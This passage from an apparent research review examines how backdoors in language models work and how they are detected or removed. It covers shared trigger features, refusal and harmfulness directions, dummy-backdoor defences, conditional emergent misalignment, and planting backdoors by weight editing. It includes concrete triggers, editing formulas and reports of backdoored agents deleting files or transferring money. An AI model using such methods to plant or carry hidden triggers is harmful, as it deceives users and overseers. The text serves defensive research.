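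The researchers also tested the five features on what they call an inductive backdoor. They trained Qwen3-8B on data that linked dates in 2027 with Israeli food and dates in other years with dishes from various countries. The model then favoured Israel on unrelated questions dated 2027, for example by naming Mossad as the best intelligence agency. None of the five features was strongly active or reliably stopped this behaviour. Two other features did control it, and both respond specifically to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. This backdoor seems to activate a particular subject that the model already represents.

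### Comparison with the defection direction

The defection direction, which comes from yes/no questions about the model's own conduct, is much better at inducing payloads than at suppressing them. Adding it produced dangerous advice on 99% of clean prompts in the country model and the wrong label on 100% in both sentiment models. Subtracting it lowered the ASR by 38% in the country model but only 4% and 1% in the sentiment models, where the trigger evidently doesn't depend on it much. Pushing a model towards "malicious" should make its advice worse even without a backdoor, so the 99% result doesn't show that the country backdoor uses this direction.

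Mahmoud and colleagues also computed the average activation difference between triggered and clean prompts for one backdoor and applied it to the others. The next table shows the results averaged over six backdoors, excluding the password lock.

| What is added or subtracted | Average suppression | Average induction |
|---|---|---|
| Defection direction | 18% | 73% |
| Mean difference from one backdoor | 43% | 61% |
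| F25828 alone | 62% | 37% |

They conclude that sparse features give more precise control in both directions. That seems right for suppression, but part of the advantage comes from having five features to choose from. Picking the best feature for each backdoor raises the average suppression to 86%, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor would not know which to pick.

### Blocking the features during training

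Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) tests whether a backdoor can form without the shared features by removing their directions from the model's activations during training. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the attack success rate from 95% to 3% for the jailbreak backdoor, 100% to 0% for watching, 89% to 2% for country and 100% to 9% for sentiment. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning, so the models did not simply fail to learn.

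The method worked less well on refusal backdoors, which Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to an overlap with the model's ordinary safety behaviour. On Gemma-3-4B, it left the country backdoor almost unchanged, at 29% compared with 32%. The Gemma results are also harder to interpret because the CAFT runs used a learning rate of 0.00002, a tenth of the standard rate, which could weaken a backdoor by itself. None of the models was tested with five other features of similar strength blocked as a control, so the experiment shows that blocking these directions hinders the backdoors, but not that it does so more than blocking others would.

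### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Defenders can test whether backdoors share an internal mechanism without identifying the features involved. They plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, train the model to answer normally when that trigger appears, and check whether the unknown backdoor has weakened too.

Suppose a model has one known and one unknown backdoor, whose triggers have separate detectors, and both detectors write along one direction that later layers use to switch off refusals. Training the model to refuse despite the known trigger could disconnect that trigger's detector, which would leave the unknown backdoor intact, or it could make later layers ignore the shared direction, which would disable both backdoors. If the unknown backdoor disappears, the second explanation becomes more likely.

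In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor, triggered by "BadMagic", in models that already had a jailbreak backdoor. They planted it with 200 examples and 200 refusals of harmful requests, and used another 200 examples to remove it. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the original, unknown backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

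| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals only | Known backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Results on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B were similar. Extra safety training therefore explains some of the effect, especially for the sentence-structure trigger, but far from all of it.

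However, the known and unknown backdoors must have the same payload. When the planted backdoor made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", removing it left the jailbreak backdoor with an attack success rate of 62% in Llama, 48% in Qwen and 84% in Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues conclude that the shared mechanism depends on the task. Their claim is narrower than that of Mahmoud and colleagues, who report features that transfer between different payloads.

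Iwahana and colleagues also looked for the common route directly. For a trigger t, they computed

change(t) = average over prompts of [h(prompt with t) − h(prompt)]

where h is the activation at the last token in a given layer. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the changes for two jailbreak triggers in the same model. From the middle layers onwards, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two literary styles, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

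Similar outputs could produce similar activations, so the researchers ran two controls. Among 99 prompts, they found four on which the two triggers led to clearly different answers, and the triggers still changed the activations in similar ways. They also tested an optimised suffix that jailbreaks the model without using either trained trigger. On 16 prompts where all three methods gave nearly the same answer, the two triggers' effects on activations resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix's. The samples are small, but both results suggest that similar outputs don't fully explain the similarity in activations. However, the training installed both backdoors together and with the same payload, so a shared mechanism would be unsurprising.

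### Does planting reveal a common route or create one?

*Backdoor Collapse* reports a similar defence that doesn't require the payloads to match. The researchers planted two triggers that both produced the reply "What can I say", and added a loss that pulled the two triggers' last-layer activations together. They then trained the models to answer normally. This reduced the average attack success rate of unknown backdoors to between 3% and 6% in three models, compared with 41% to 90% after fine-tuning on clean data alone.

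The proposed explanation is "answer overwriting". After the known backdoor is planted, the unknown trigger also tends to produce "What can I say", so correcting that reply corrects both backdoors. In the visualisations, the two triggers follow different paths through the middle layers and converge only in the last, where inputs with the same reply look alike under any mechanism.

Head ablations, which replace one head's learned attention with even attention over all earlier tokens, show the effect of planting more clearly. In a Qwen2.5-7B model with the original trigger "Current year 2024", ablating a head in the critical layer lowered the attack success rate by about 40% before planting. For the two planted triggers, the average drops were 54% and 48%, and individual heads ranged from 38% to 60%. After planting, the drop for the original trigger rose to 94%, and its critical layer moved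 from layer 18 to layer 4, the same critical layer as the planted backdoors.

The critical layers also shifted in a second model, whose backdoor was installed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The figures below are the average drop in attack success rate (ASR) from ablating one head in each layer.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 28.4% | 97.0% | 22.3% | 18.9% | 97.0% |
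| After planting | 92.8% | 22.1% | 84.7% | 96.0% | 19.5% |

The critical layers moved, which suggests that planting the second backdoor created the common route by connecting the old trigger to the new payload. If the two backdoors had shared a route from the beginning, those layers should have stayed roughly where they were. A successful defence of this kind is therefore poor evidence that independently trained backdoors share features.

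For the original trigger, the ablation results may reflect general disruption. The drop before planting was between 39.8% and 43.2% whichever head in the layer the researchers ablated, but heads usually differ a great deal in how much they matter to a particular behaviour. The paper reports no accuracy on clean prompts under the same ablation, which would have helped to check this.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, also found that planting a second backdoor can redirect the first one's trigger. In over a hundred experiments on Qwen3-8B agents, with payloads such as deleting a folder or transferring money, the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In 19 runs the old trigger set off the new payload, and in 15 the old backdoor survived intact. Training the model to ignore the planted trigger then removed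 nearly all the surviving backdoors, even though the old and new payloads differed.

This seems to conflict with the failure across payloads in the jailbreak experiments, but the agent backdoors had more in common than their payloads suggest. In each one, the agent announced that it had detected a trigger and then carried out a task the user hadn't requested. Huang and colleagues could also remove the malicious action while the agent still announced the trigger every time, so detection can remain after the payload is gone. They did not test whether equally long training on harmless tasks would also have erased the old backdoors, so some of the 56% may be ordinary forgetting.

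### Other explanations for the shared features

The six fine-tuned backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues compared were all trained with the same LoRA rank, learning rate and number of passes. The only backdoor made in a clearly different way was the edited one, and transfer was weakest there, which undercuts their argument that the training procedures are too varied to explain the shared features. To separate the effect of the training recipe from that of the backdoor, they would need to install the same payload with several fine-tuning methods and see whether the same features recur. The defence in *Backdoor Collapse* worked on backdoors from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and editing, but planting may itself create the common route, so this result doesn't settle the question.

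The shared features might also come from fine-tuning itself, whatever the data. Fine-tuning on harmless data with the same settings would test this directly, by showing whether the five features still rank highest, but Mahmoud and colleagues don't report such a control. The model with the inductive backdoor is a partial substitute, because it was also fine-tuned and the shared features were not strongly active in it. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a better design, in which pairs of models are trained from the same base with identical settings, one on poisoned data and one on clean data. Comparing the two should cancel any general effect of fine-tuning. The researchers combined what many such pairs had in common into several "prototypes", and a defence based on these outperformed six others. This supports the idea that backdoors share some effects that are specific to them, though the defence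 used several prototypes instead of one universal signature.

Alternatively, the features may respond to strange text or to an abrupt change in behaviour. Most triggers are odd insertions, and Mahmoud and colleagues made their clean prompts by deleting the trigger, so a feature for odd text would separate triggered prompts from clean ones well. In data from Iwahana and colleagues, before they had planted anything, "BadMagic" made the Llama model with the random-string backdoor comply with 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% without any trigger. Requests in biblical style also got past refusal 82% to 86% of the time in all three backdoored Llama models, none of which had been trained on that style. These backdoors may respond to unusual wording in general, or the biblical rewriting may get past refusals even in a clean model, for which there is no figure.

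If a backdoor responds to unusual text in general, training the model to refuse harmful requests despite one odd string could weaken that backdoor, even without planting another one first. Iwahana and colleagues compared their method with refusal training on ordinary harmful requests, but not with the removal step alone. Testing the removal step alone would show whether planting a backdoor contributes anything.

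Steering can also break a model. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report whether the steered text was coherent or how steering with random features at the same strength affects the model. These omissions matter most for suppression, because a jailbroken model that produces gibberish no longer counts as harmful. They also matter for sentiment, where a model guessing at random would give the attacker's label half the time. Breaking the model can't explain why adding F25828 produced the watching message on 98% of clean prompts, since a broken model would not write that sentence by accident. But this payload was one of the three used to find the features, so the result provides little evidence about transfer.

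General defences based on what backdoors share have had mixed results. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) build several synthetic backdoored versions of a model, look for MLP changes that recur across them, and suppress the parts involved before further fine-tuning. When Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested this method on six backdoors in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, the average attack success rate fell from about 99% to 38% in Gemma-3-4B and 28% in Qwen3-4B. The standard deviations were 35 and 29 percentage points, so the method worked far better on some backdoors than on others. Kim, Lampos and Drayson also found that the direction for a backdoor that insults the user overlaps with the directions for refusal. Some of what backdoors share may therefore be the mechanism that ordinarily controls whether the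 model complies with a request.

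## Whether harmful backdoors work through refusal and harmfulness directions

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak backdoor makes such a model comply when the trigger is present. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that such a backdoor removes a behaviour instead of adding one. The trigger only has to interfere with whatever normally leads to a refusal.

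A backdoor could make a model comply with a harmful request by making the model treat the request as harmless. It could also leave the model's recognition of harm intact but stop that recognition from causing a refusal. Or it could leave both the harmfulness and refusal signals unchanged and produce the compliant answer by another route. Researchers have found directions for harmfulness and refusal in ordinary chat models, so they could test these possibilities in backdoored models, but very few have.

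### How researchers find the refusal direction

The method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens that the chat format places after the instruction. For each layer and each of these positions, they computed

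r = average of h(harmful instructions) − average of h(harmless instructions)

This gives many candidate directions. To choose one, they tested each candidate on separate instructions, both by removing it and by adding it. Removing it means replacing every activation h, at all layers and tokens, with

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Adding it means replacing h with h + r at every token, but only in the layer where the researchers found r.

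Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chosen direction made them refuse much less often and give harmful answers much more often. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The direction seems specific to refusals on safety grounds. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) confirms that one direction is enough to suppress these refusals, but finds that refusals for other reasons have a more complex geometry and that removing that direction hardly affects them.

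Even safety refusals don't depend on the standard refusal direction alone. Kim and colleagues removed three other refusal-related directions from two backdoored models, Gemma and Qwen, while leaving the standard one in place. They then tested each model on 128 harmful requests it had previously refused. Gemma refused 27% of them and Qwen 59%, although random changes of the same size also caused some of the drop. A trigger could therefore weaken refusal without changing the standard direction much.

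### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues derived their direction by comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones. The models refuse the harmful instructions and answer the harmless ones, so the direction could represent either the harm or the coming refusal.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes the two by token position. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations group by whether the instruction is harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's closing tokens, they group by whether the model will refuse, so harmful instructions that the model accepts group with accepted harmless ones. A difference between average activations therefore gives a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt.

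Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions. To distinguish their effects, the researchers appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless instructions. The models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

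The evidence about the harmfulness direction is strong, because a direction that only promoted refusals would not produce "Certainly". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. The researchers interpret the unchanged "No" as evidence that this direction doesn't affect the model's judgement of harm, but a direction that simply promotes words of refusal could also promote "No", whatever the model's judgement.

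In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the refusal and harmfulness directions layer by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the two are most alike around layer 12 and most distinct in the late layers. In a late layer, the researchers then measured three kinds of jailbreak prompt, which get past refusals through wording alone.

| Jailbreak prompt | Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading |
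|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to play a character | high | low |
| Rewords the request | low | high |
| Disguises the request as code | low | low |

All of these patterns can end in compliance, and the model can comply with the reworded requests even when the refusal reading is high. Chua and colleagues also found that the harmfulness signal returns once the model starts writing a harmful answer, strongly for the first two kinds of prompt and more weakly for the code prompts. The signal usually returns too late to stop the answer.

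These results don't carry over directly to backdoors, because a prompt can change only a model's activations, while fine-tuning can also change what later layers do with them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions has minimal impact on its internal judgement of harmfulness. This is a closer precedent, since jailbreak backdoors come from similar training, except that the model learns to comply only when the trigger is present. So a natural first guess is that the trigger suppresses refusal and leaves the recognition of harm intact. But the model also has to learn to detect the trigger, and that detection could affect its processing at any point before the answer.

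### What each possibility predicts

Suppose researchers run a backdoored model on a harmful request with and without the trigger. They measure harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt. Then they rerun the triggered prompt, each time resetting one of these readings to its value without the trigger.

| Effect of the trigger | Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading | Result of resetting harmfulness | Result of resetting refusal |
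|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses refusal | stays high | falls | still complies | refuses |
| Hides the harm | falls | falls | refuses | refuses |
| Bypasses both | stays high | stays high | still complies | still complies |

The size of an intervention affects what it can show. Arditi and colleagues made a model refuse a question about yoga by adding the refusal direction to its activations, so a large enough addition will probably make a backdoored model refuse too. That would show only that the later layers still respond to the direction. Resetting the activations' component along the direction to its value without the trigger tests whether the trigger works by changing that component.

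Removing the refusal direction on untriggered prompts is not a useful test of whether a backdoor works through that direction. Removing it reproduces the payload, but it also makes ordinary chat models comply, so the result would be the same whatever the trigger does.

The last possibility in the table is the hardest to establish. If both readings stay high, the backdoor may bypass refusal, or the directions may not capture the relevant signal. Kim and colleagues found additional refusal directions, which makes the second explanation plausible. Researchers would also have to recompute the directions in the backdoored model, because fine-tuning may have moved them.

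### Triggered requests that resemble benign ones

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, researchers planted three jailbreak backdoors in each of two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 50 harmful requests with the trigger for training and another 50 for testing. They compared the activations for triggered harmful requests, untriggered harmful requests and 100 benign instructions.

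In layer 1 of the Llama model, harmful requests have similar representations with and without the trigger, and both differ clearly from benign instructions. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests have moved towards the benign instructions and away from the untriggered harmful requests. In layer 31, close to the output, the triggered requests have a higher average cosine similarity to benign instructions than to untriggered harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the trigger makes the model process harmful requests as benign.

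This pattern is consistent with the trigger hiding the harm, but suppressing refusal alone could also produce it. As an invented example, suppose an activation has three components that represent harmfulness, refusal and everything else. A benign instruction has the activation (0, 0, 10) and a harmful request has (4, 10, 10). A trigger that removes only the refusal signal changes the harmful request's activation to (4, 0, 10). This is now closer to the benign instruction (cosine similarity 0.93) than to the original harmful request (0.73), even though its harmfulness component is still 4.

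*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* shows that, even without a backdoor, the hidden states of harmful instructions the model accepts cluster with those of accepted harmless ones at the end of the prompt. The pruning study doesn't separate its measurements by token position, so it can't show whether the harmfulness or the refusal signal changed. Its layer 31 result is especially uninformative because the model is about to write a compliant answer. The shift in layers 11 and 21 is better evidence that the trigger acts well before the output, and it counts somewhat against a complete bypass.

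The researchers also tried to remove the backdoors by scaling down the weights of about 0.1% of the neurons. They chose MLP neurons whose average activation on triggered harmful requests was much higher than on ordinary prompts, or had the opposite sign. The table shows the average ASR over four backdoors per model, two installed by fine-tuning and two by editing the weights.

| Model | Before pruning | After pruning |
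|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 30.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 0.2% |

The pruned models kept about 97% of their scores on ordinary tasks, so the pruning didn't simply break them. Their representations of triggered requests no longer moved towards those of benign instructions in the middle layers, and ended up near those of untriggered harmful requests in the last layers. This is good evidence that the backdoors depend on a small group of MLP neurons, as earlier work on LoRA adapters also suggested.

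But it doesn't show what these neurons do. The comparison that identified them would pick out neurons that detect the trigger as readily as neurons that suppress refusal, and removing either kind should restore the refusal. Testing harmless requests with the trigger would have helped to tell them apart. A neuron that detects the trigger should respond to those requests too, but a neuron that suppresses refusal may not, because there is no refusal to suppress.

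### How many words act as triggers?

The same study reports that triggers other than the original also work. The researchers cut each trigger into pieces and tested each piece on the 50 held-out requests.

| Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ASR | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| **BadMagic** (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| BadM | 32% | 48% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
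| **Discussing OpenAI** (full trigger) | 66% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 44% |
| Dis | 36% | 24% |
| **Current year: 2024** (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |
| Cur | 30% | 22% |

"OpenAI" alone is as effective as the full trigger phrase in both models, and "BadM" is nearly as effective as "BadMagic" in Qwen. The detector for a jailbreak backdoor can evidently respond to part of the trigger, as both Lelle and Bullwinkel et al. found for other payloads.

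The low success rates are harder to interpret because the study doesn't report a rate for requests without added text. In the Llama model, every piece scored at least 30%, even "Cur" and "gic". Fine-tuning may have weakened that model's refusals in general, so that it complies with about a third of harmful requests whatever text is added. In the Qwen model with the BadMagic backdoor, "gic" scored only 6%, which suggests that general compliance is low there and that the 48% for "BadM" comes from the backdoor.

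Moving the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" from the beginning of the request to the end also reduced the attack success rate from 66% to 18% in Llama and from 38% to 18% in Qwen, although the researchers call the effect of position minimal.

They then ran an automated search for strings that make the model respond to harmful requests as it does to benign ones. The search found garbled strings that were unrelated to the planted triggers but worked about as well (80% on average in Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 82% for the planted triggers). The researchers treat these strings as further triggers for the backdoor. However, similar searches also find strings that jailbreak models without a backdoor, and the researchers didn't test theirs on clean models.

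Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, searched their own backdoored models for the planted trigger but found generic jailbreaks instead. Many tokens they hadn't planted also had high success rates, and the models had become more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. Some of what looks like a loose trigger detector may therefore be a general weakening of refusal that comes with this kind of fine-tuning.

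### Direct tests of the refusal direction

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) report the clearest direct measurement in *The Model Plants the Trigger*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply with harmful requests if the word "dormant" appeared in the model's own previous reply. For each of 100 harmful requests, they compared two conversations that differed in one word of that reply, "dormant" or "serene". They measured the projection of the final-layer activation at the request's last token onto the refusal direction.

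The average reading fell from 71.0 without the trigger to 67.9 with it, and individual readings fell in 95 of the 100 pairs. A drop this consistent is very unlikely to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues call the drop direct proof that the backdoor suppresses the refusal signal.

The drop is only about 4% of the original reading, though, and its importance depends on the average reading for harmless requests, which the paper doesn't report. On this measure, the trigger would have moved harmful requests most of the way to looking harmless if that average were 67, but hardly at all if it were 20. In other tests, versions of this model complied with 94% to 99% of triggered requests, so there should be a large change just before the output under any mechanism. Either harmful and harmless requests have similar readings in this layer, or the direction misses most of what separates compliance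 from refusal there. This test used only the final layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues searched across layers for the direction with the strongest effect.

The experiment also doesn't include a clean model for comparison, and "dormant" and "serene" might have slightly different effects even in a clean model. It includes no intervention and doesn't measure harmfulness. It therefore provides weak evidence that the trigger suppresses refusal and no evidence about whether the trigger hides the harm.

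Hughes and colleagues compared the length of the refusal direction, layer by layer, in clean and backdoored versions of six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. This length is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. It hardly changed in most of the models and was slightly shorter in the middle layers of a few. One would expect this if the backdoor leaves ordinary refusals alone, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the trigger is present.

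The post summarising *ToxScreen* (2026) also reports that the backdoor and the model's own "anti-refusal" direction "seem to be unrelated". The paper itself makes the more cautious claim that the linear representation of a backdoor often doesn't match that of the attacker's objective. This counts against the simplest version of refusal suppression, in which the trigger adds a negative multiple of the refusal direction. But the backdoor could still work through refusal indirectly. If the trigger adds a signal along some other direction, and that signal causes a later layer to write less of the refusal direction, the trigger state and the refusal direction would look unrelated.

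One of Hughes and colleagues' detection methods gives some support to an indirect effect. They suspected that a planted trigger would disconnect the refusal output from the weights that normally produce it, while an ordinary jailbreak would only lower that output. They scored tokens by how much each changed the model's reliance on those weights and combined this score with the refusal reading. The method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two searches without this score. Planted triggers therefore do seem to affect the refusal computation differently from generic jailbreaks, though the 42% success rate leaves many triggers that don't fit this description.

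Kim and colleagues came closest to testing this with an intervention. They added the refusal direction to backdoored models on 128 harmful requests that the models had previously complied with. The refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 34.4% in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.8% to 38.3% in Qwen3-4B. Adding random directions never raised the rate above 9.4%. The refusal direction evidently still works after backdoor training, but adding it only partly restores refusal. The payload in these models was a change in sentiment, not compliance with harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't test whether a jailbreak trigger acts on the refusal direction.

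None of these studies resets activations along the refusal or harmfulness direction in a model with a jailbreak backdoor. On present evidence, these backdoors most likely work by suppressing refusal, mainly because fine-tuning for compliance leaves the model's recognition of harm largely intact and the one direct measurement supports this explanation.

### Triggers that switch on general misconduct

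Some backdoors change more than the model's response to harmful requests. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that this misalignment can depend on a trigger, even one that nobody intended.

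In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, where the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were normal. They then asked ordinary questions and versions of the same questions related to fish or the sea. With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave a misaligned answer to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" 8.7% of the time and to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry 4.3% of the time, while the ordinary versions never produced a misaligned answer.

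Mixing insecure code with harmless conversations made the effect larger. The trigger was a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the format of the code examples.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, with the format | GPT-4.1, with the format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the format, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1, even with 90% insecure code. Later training on 10,000 harmless conversations made the models look safe on standard questions but did not remove the triggered behaviour.

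Loss of refusal can't explain these answers. A bored person on a fishing trip hasn't asked for anything a model should refuse, so there is no refusal for the trigger to suppress. A popular alternative explanation is that the models already represent different personas, or kinds of character, and fine-tuning strengthens a malicious one. Dubiński and colleagues extend this idea to "conditional personas", which appear only when the prompt contains the right cue. On this view, training would connect a new trigger to a persona the model could already produce.

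The main argument for this view is that the behaviour is broad. Fine-tuning a model on recipes that contain poison doesn't teach it what a malicious adviser would say about making money. If it gives such advice anyway, it is probably using something it learned before the fine-tuning. That could be a single feature, but several related features could produce the same answers.

Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment under the coding format, averaged over all questions, rose with the share of insecure code. On some questions, including one that offers to grant the model a wish, it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. They trained six models at each of three key shares, and the difference between the peak and the low point was larger than the uncertainty. This result fits poorly with a single persona that grows stronger as the model sees more bad data, because misalignment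 should then rise on every question. But heavy training on code might interfere with the answers to some questions, so the result doesn't rule out a shared persona.

The cues can also be superficial. Some developers add an instruction to the training data that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, so that the model won't generalise from it. Dubiński and colleagues found that this instruction then triggers the behaviour, and that harmless instructions of a similar form can trigger it too, even ones with the opposite meaning. The detector apparently responds partly to the form of the prompt, so the model is unlikely to behave badly only because the instruction permits it.

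These are all measurements of behaviour, so they can't show whether the trigger activates a persona feature. Studies of models that misbehave without a trigger do examine internal features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the general misconduct to persona features, and *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tries to prevent it by blocking selected sparse autoencoder features. Kassem and colleagues' feature for risky financial advice also worked in the original model, which fits the idea that the persona was there before fine-tuning. But a feature that controls misconduct in a model that always misbehaves may not be the one that a trigger activates.

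*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that refusal depends on persona. If so, a jailbreak trigger could suppress refusal and lower the refusal reading by changing the persona, without acting on refusal directly. To distinguish this from direct suppression, researchers would have to reset the persona signal in a triggered run and see whether refusal returns.

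A similar test would work for conditional misalignment. Researchers could take a persona feature from the model before fine-tuning and check whether the cue makes it more active in the fine-tuned model. They could then remove the feature to see whether the misaligned answers stop. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are closed models, so outside researchers can't examine their activations. But Dubiński and colleagues also reproduced the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public.

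## Backdoors written in by knowledge editing or a single added vector

Most of the studies so far start from a trained backdoor and work back to its mechanism. Researchers can also make a small, chosen change to a model and check whether a backdoor appears. If one does, they know exactly what differs from the original model, and therefore how small a change is enough to create a backdoor.

Two methods have worked for adding backdoors. Knowledge editing computes a change to chosen weights that makes the model produce a given output for a given input. The other method leaves the weights unchanged and adds one constant vector to the model's activations at a fixed position.

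### An MLP as a memory

Knowledge editing treats the MLP as a lookup table. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, conjectured that each neuron's input weights act as a key, which matches a pattern in the text. Its output weights act as a value, which favours the words that tend to follow that pattern. Editing methods use these terms slightly differently. For them, the key k is the full list of neuron activations at one token, and the value v is what the MLP writes there:

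k = σ(W₁h + b₁)

v = Wk

Here W is the output matrix (W₂ in the earlier notation), without the constant b₂. The vector v is the sum of the neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

An edit should make W return a new value v* for one key k* and disturb everything else as little as possible. Both Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DualEdit*, and Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, start from this problem:

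minimise ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖, subject to Ŵk* = v*

The columns of K₀ are keys from ordinary text, and V₀ holds the values that W returns for them. The exact solution is

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*), where C = K₀K₀ᵀ

The matrix C records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction among the keys. The formula is easier to read through its effect on an arbitrary key k:

Ŵk = Wk + s(k) · (v* − Wk*)

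s(k) = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The edit therefore consists of one detector, s, and one vector that the MLP writes in proportion to s. For the chosen key, s is 1. Dividing by C makes s small for keys that are common in ordinary text.

In an example with invented numbers, v holds a score for "tea" and a score for "coffee". A hundred stored prompts about drinks each have the key (1, 0), for which W returns (3, 0), or "tea". One unusual prompt has the key (0, 1), for which W returns (0, 0). The name of a made-up café has the key (1, 1), for which W also returns (3, 0). The edit should change this last output to (0, 3), or "coffee", so the required change is (−3, 3). C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so s(k) = (0.01k₁ + k₂) / 1.01.

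| Prompt | Key | Value before | s | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The café | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | 1 | (0, 3) |
| Common prompts about drinks | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.01 | (2.97, 0.03) |
| The unusual prompt | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.99 | (−2.97, 2.97) |

The outputs for the hundred common prompts hardly change, because the detector uses the part of the café's key that those prompts don't use. The unusual prompt now returns "coffee" too, because a single example contributes little to C.

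The result is much worse if the café has an everyday name whose key is (1, 0.1). Then s is 0.5 for the common prompts, and all hundred end up at (1.5, 1.5), with tea and coffee tied. An edit is therefore precise only if its key differs from the keys of ordinary text.

### The trigger as key and the payload as value

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of edit to write backdoors. The key is the list of neuron activations at the trigger's token. The value is a vector that makes the payload most likely when it replaces the MLP's output at that token.

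Editing a fact takes only one key-value pair, but a backdoor has to work whatever text surrounds the trigger, and that text alters the trigger's key. BadEdit therefore combines pairs from 15 examples. It also includes pairs from the same examples without the trigger, to protect the normal answers, and spreads the change over three neighbouring layers. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, the attack success rate was between 96% and 100% on four tasks. The payloads were a wrong label, a wrong fact and a negative opinion.

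The edit only links the trigger's key to a new value, leaving the attention heads, the MLPs' input weights and all later layers unchanged. The original model must therefore already give the trigger a distinctive key, and its later layers must already be able to turn the new value into the payload. This shows that a backdoor can work the way the gate hypothesis describes, with no new mechanism for the payload and almost none for the trigger.

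The link can be written into many different layers. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, edits anywhere from about layer 15 to layer 35 had success rates close to 100%, while edits in the first ten or last five layers did much worse. The late edits probably did worse because the new value appears at the trigger's token, and too few layers remain for attention to carry it to the end of the prompt.

When the trigger is the last token of the prompt, editing the last block works well. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 18 backdoors into three small models by editing their weights. The trigger was the symbol "§", and the payload was to call a positive review negative. The editing model received no hint about where to make the change, and 17 of the 18 edits ended up in the last block.

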